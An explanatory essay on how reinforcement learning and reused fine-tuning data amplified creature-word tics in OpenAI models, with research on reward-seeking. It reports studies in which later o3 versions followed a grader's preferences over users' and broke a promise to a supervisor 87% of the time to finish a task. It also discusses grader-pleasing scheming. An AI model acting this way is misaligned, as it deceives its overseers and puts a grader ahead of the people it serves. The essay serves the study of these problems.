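Developers often use a model's outputs in later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word, and the word becomes more common. Some of those outputs then become fine-tuning examples, which make the model more likely to use the word again.

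A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Fine-tuning alone would roughly preserve the rate at which goblins appear in the examples. The rate grows when fine-tuning is combined with a reward that favors goblins. Suppose goblins appear in 1 of every 1,000 answers and reinforcement learning triples the rate. If the next model learns from the resulting answers, it starts at 3 in 1,000 and finishes at 9, and its successor finishes at 27. If developers instead started each model from the original data, every generation would start at 1 and finish at 3. Using only the highest-scoring answers as examples would speed up the growth.

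This is the least certain part of OpenAI's account, because the company found creature words in the data but only inferred their effect on the model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may have affected it directly as well as through the reused examples. Training two copies of a model, one with the creature examples and one without, would show how much the examples matter.

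The loop also explains how a habit grows, but not why this one began with goblins rather than, say, wizards. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may predate GPT-5.1.

### Why nobody had to want goblins

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never targets it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes between generations. For a trait that anyone can identify from the output alone, such as the presence of a goblin, the equation is

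change in the trait's average level = Cov( ω, s )

where s is the amount of the trait in an output, ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together.

Suppose half of a model's answers are playful. Goblins appear in 4% of the playful answers and 0.5% of the others, or 2.25% overall. Training with a judge that rewards playfulness and ignores goblins then raises the playful share to 90%. If nothing else changes, ω, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, is 1.8 for playful answers and 0.2 for the rest. The covariance between ω and the presence of goblins is 0.014, and goblins rise to 3.65% of answers.

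In this example, hitchhiking on playfulness can raise the share of answers that mention goblins to at most 4%, which is their share among playful answers. A higher share would require another cause, such as a judge that prefers goblins among equally playful answers, or a link between goblins and some other rewarded quality.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In runs where the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint on a separate test. Following hints had been rewarded indirectly, because a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options. The equation closely tracked the change in how often the model followed hints.

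How far a trait spreads also depends on how common it is to begin with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behavior's frequency after supervised fine-tuning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its course through reinforcement learning better than frequency alone. Predictions from a similar equation for the reward itself, with one constant fitted to a single run, correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Developers could use frequency and advantage to look for verbal tics before a long run begins, at least for words they think to count.

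The goblins could therefore have come from several reasonable decisions. One team wants a playful personality, a judge scores lively answers higher, and another team reuses good outputs as examples. The pattern is hard to notice from a single answer, which shows only one charming goblin. The same process might help explain why models keep writing about Elias and his lighthouse, and a judge that overrates ornate nonsense could start a similar loop.

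### Removing them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the retirement. The drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, and moving its users to another personality could remove most of those without any retraining.

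These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed its tendency to mention goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction against this to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention six named creatures, or any other animals or creatures, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

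An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction and bring the goblins back. Removing the reward is a better repair because training then stops reinforcing the habit. Filtering the data has the same weakness as banning character names, since a model that still tends to produce whimsical images may start using a creature that isn't on the list. The full test would be a model trained entirely after the repair, and OpenAI couldn't yet report results from one in April.

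### A taste for goblins or a wish to please

A model rewarded for playful metaphors might acquire the habit of using them, or it might learn to work out what its grader likes and supply that. Both would produce the same answers in training. But if the model came to believe that graders now disliked such metaphors, a model with the habit would keep using them, while one seeking approval would stop.

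Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a test on this idea. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what different authorities want. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while another learned the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks that the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

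The documents had to describe graders and users as having conflicting preferences. A model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may reasonably infer that users like them too, and adopt them to help the user.

The researchers used 14 coding tests to measure three style choices that have no right answer. On average, later versions of o3 followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

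The difference also showed up in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

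Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the change, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. However, the result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and did not find the effect.

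### Why varied training could favor pleasing the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favors strategies that work across many environments. Trying to please the grader is one such strategy, because every environment has a grader.

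Suppose each successful use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01, and training allows up to 1,000 successes. In a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy can each get all 1,000, so whichever started out more common stays ahead. If training is split evenly across 50 environments, each local trick works in only one of them and gets 20 successes, which raises its odds by a factor of 1.2. The general strategy still gets 1,000, which raises its odds by a factor of about 21,000, so it could overtake the local tricks even if it started out a thousand times rarer.

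This assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over completely to the others. *Physics of RL*, which explores the same hypothesis in a toy model, also found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare.

### What carries over to creative work

Neither the o3 experiments nor the framework is about creative tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims about o3 to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, which they chose partly because coding tasks contain clear clues about how they are graded, such as tests that the program must pass. A story prompt has fewer such clues. The 87% and 9% therefore don't measure how often a model writing stories would put a judge's taste ahead of a reader's.

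The method should carry over to story models more easily than the numbers, since a preference for double quotation marks is stylistic, like a preference for creature metaphors. Researchers could teach two copies of a story model opposite beliefs about whether graders or readers enjoy goblins, then count the goblins in each copy's stories.

Varied training may favor strategies that work across many prompts in storytelling too, but those strategies don't necessarily involve thinking about the grader. A goblin metaphor can fit an answer about taxes as easily as one about black holes, while a joke that depends on two sisters inheriting geese works in one story. Training on a wider range of creative prompts might therefore strengthen stylistic habits that fit many prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

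Habit looks like the better explanation for the references to goblins, because they spread to ordinary conversations where the Nerdy reward had never applied. This fits a theory that Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* attributes to the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. In this theory, quirks of style are reflexes that carry over from training to everyday use, while elaborate scheming to satisfy a grader mostly stays in situations that look graded. The theory rests largely on one person's experience with two models. The references could also have come from a model that believed all graders like creatures.

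If the model has learned only a habit, removing the reward and the examples should gradually weaken that habit. If it has learned to find what its judge scores highly, the goblins will disappear, but the model will then produce whatever the next judge overrates.
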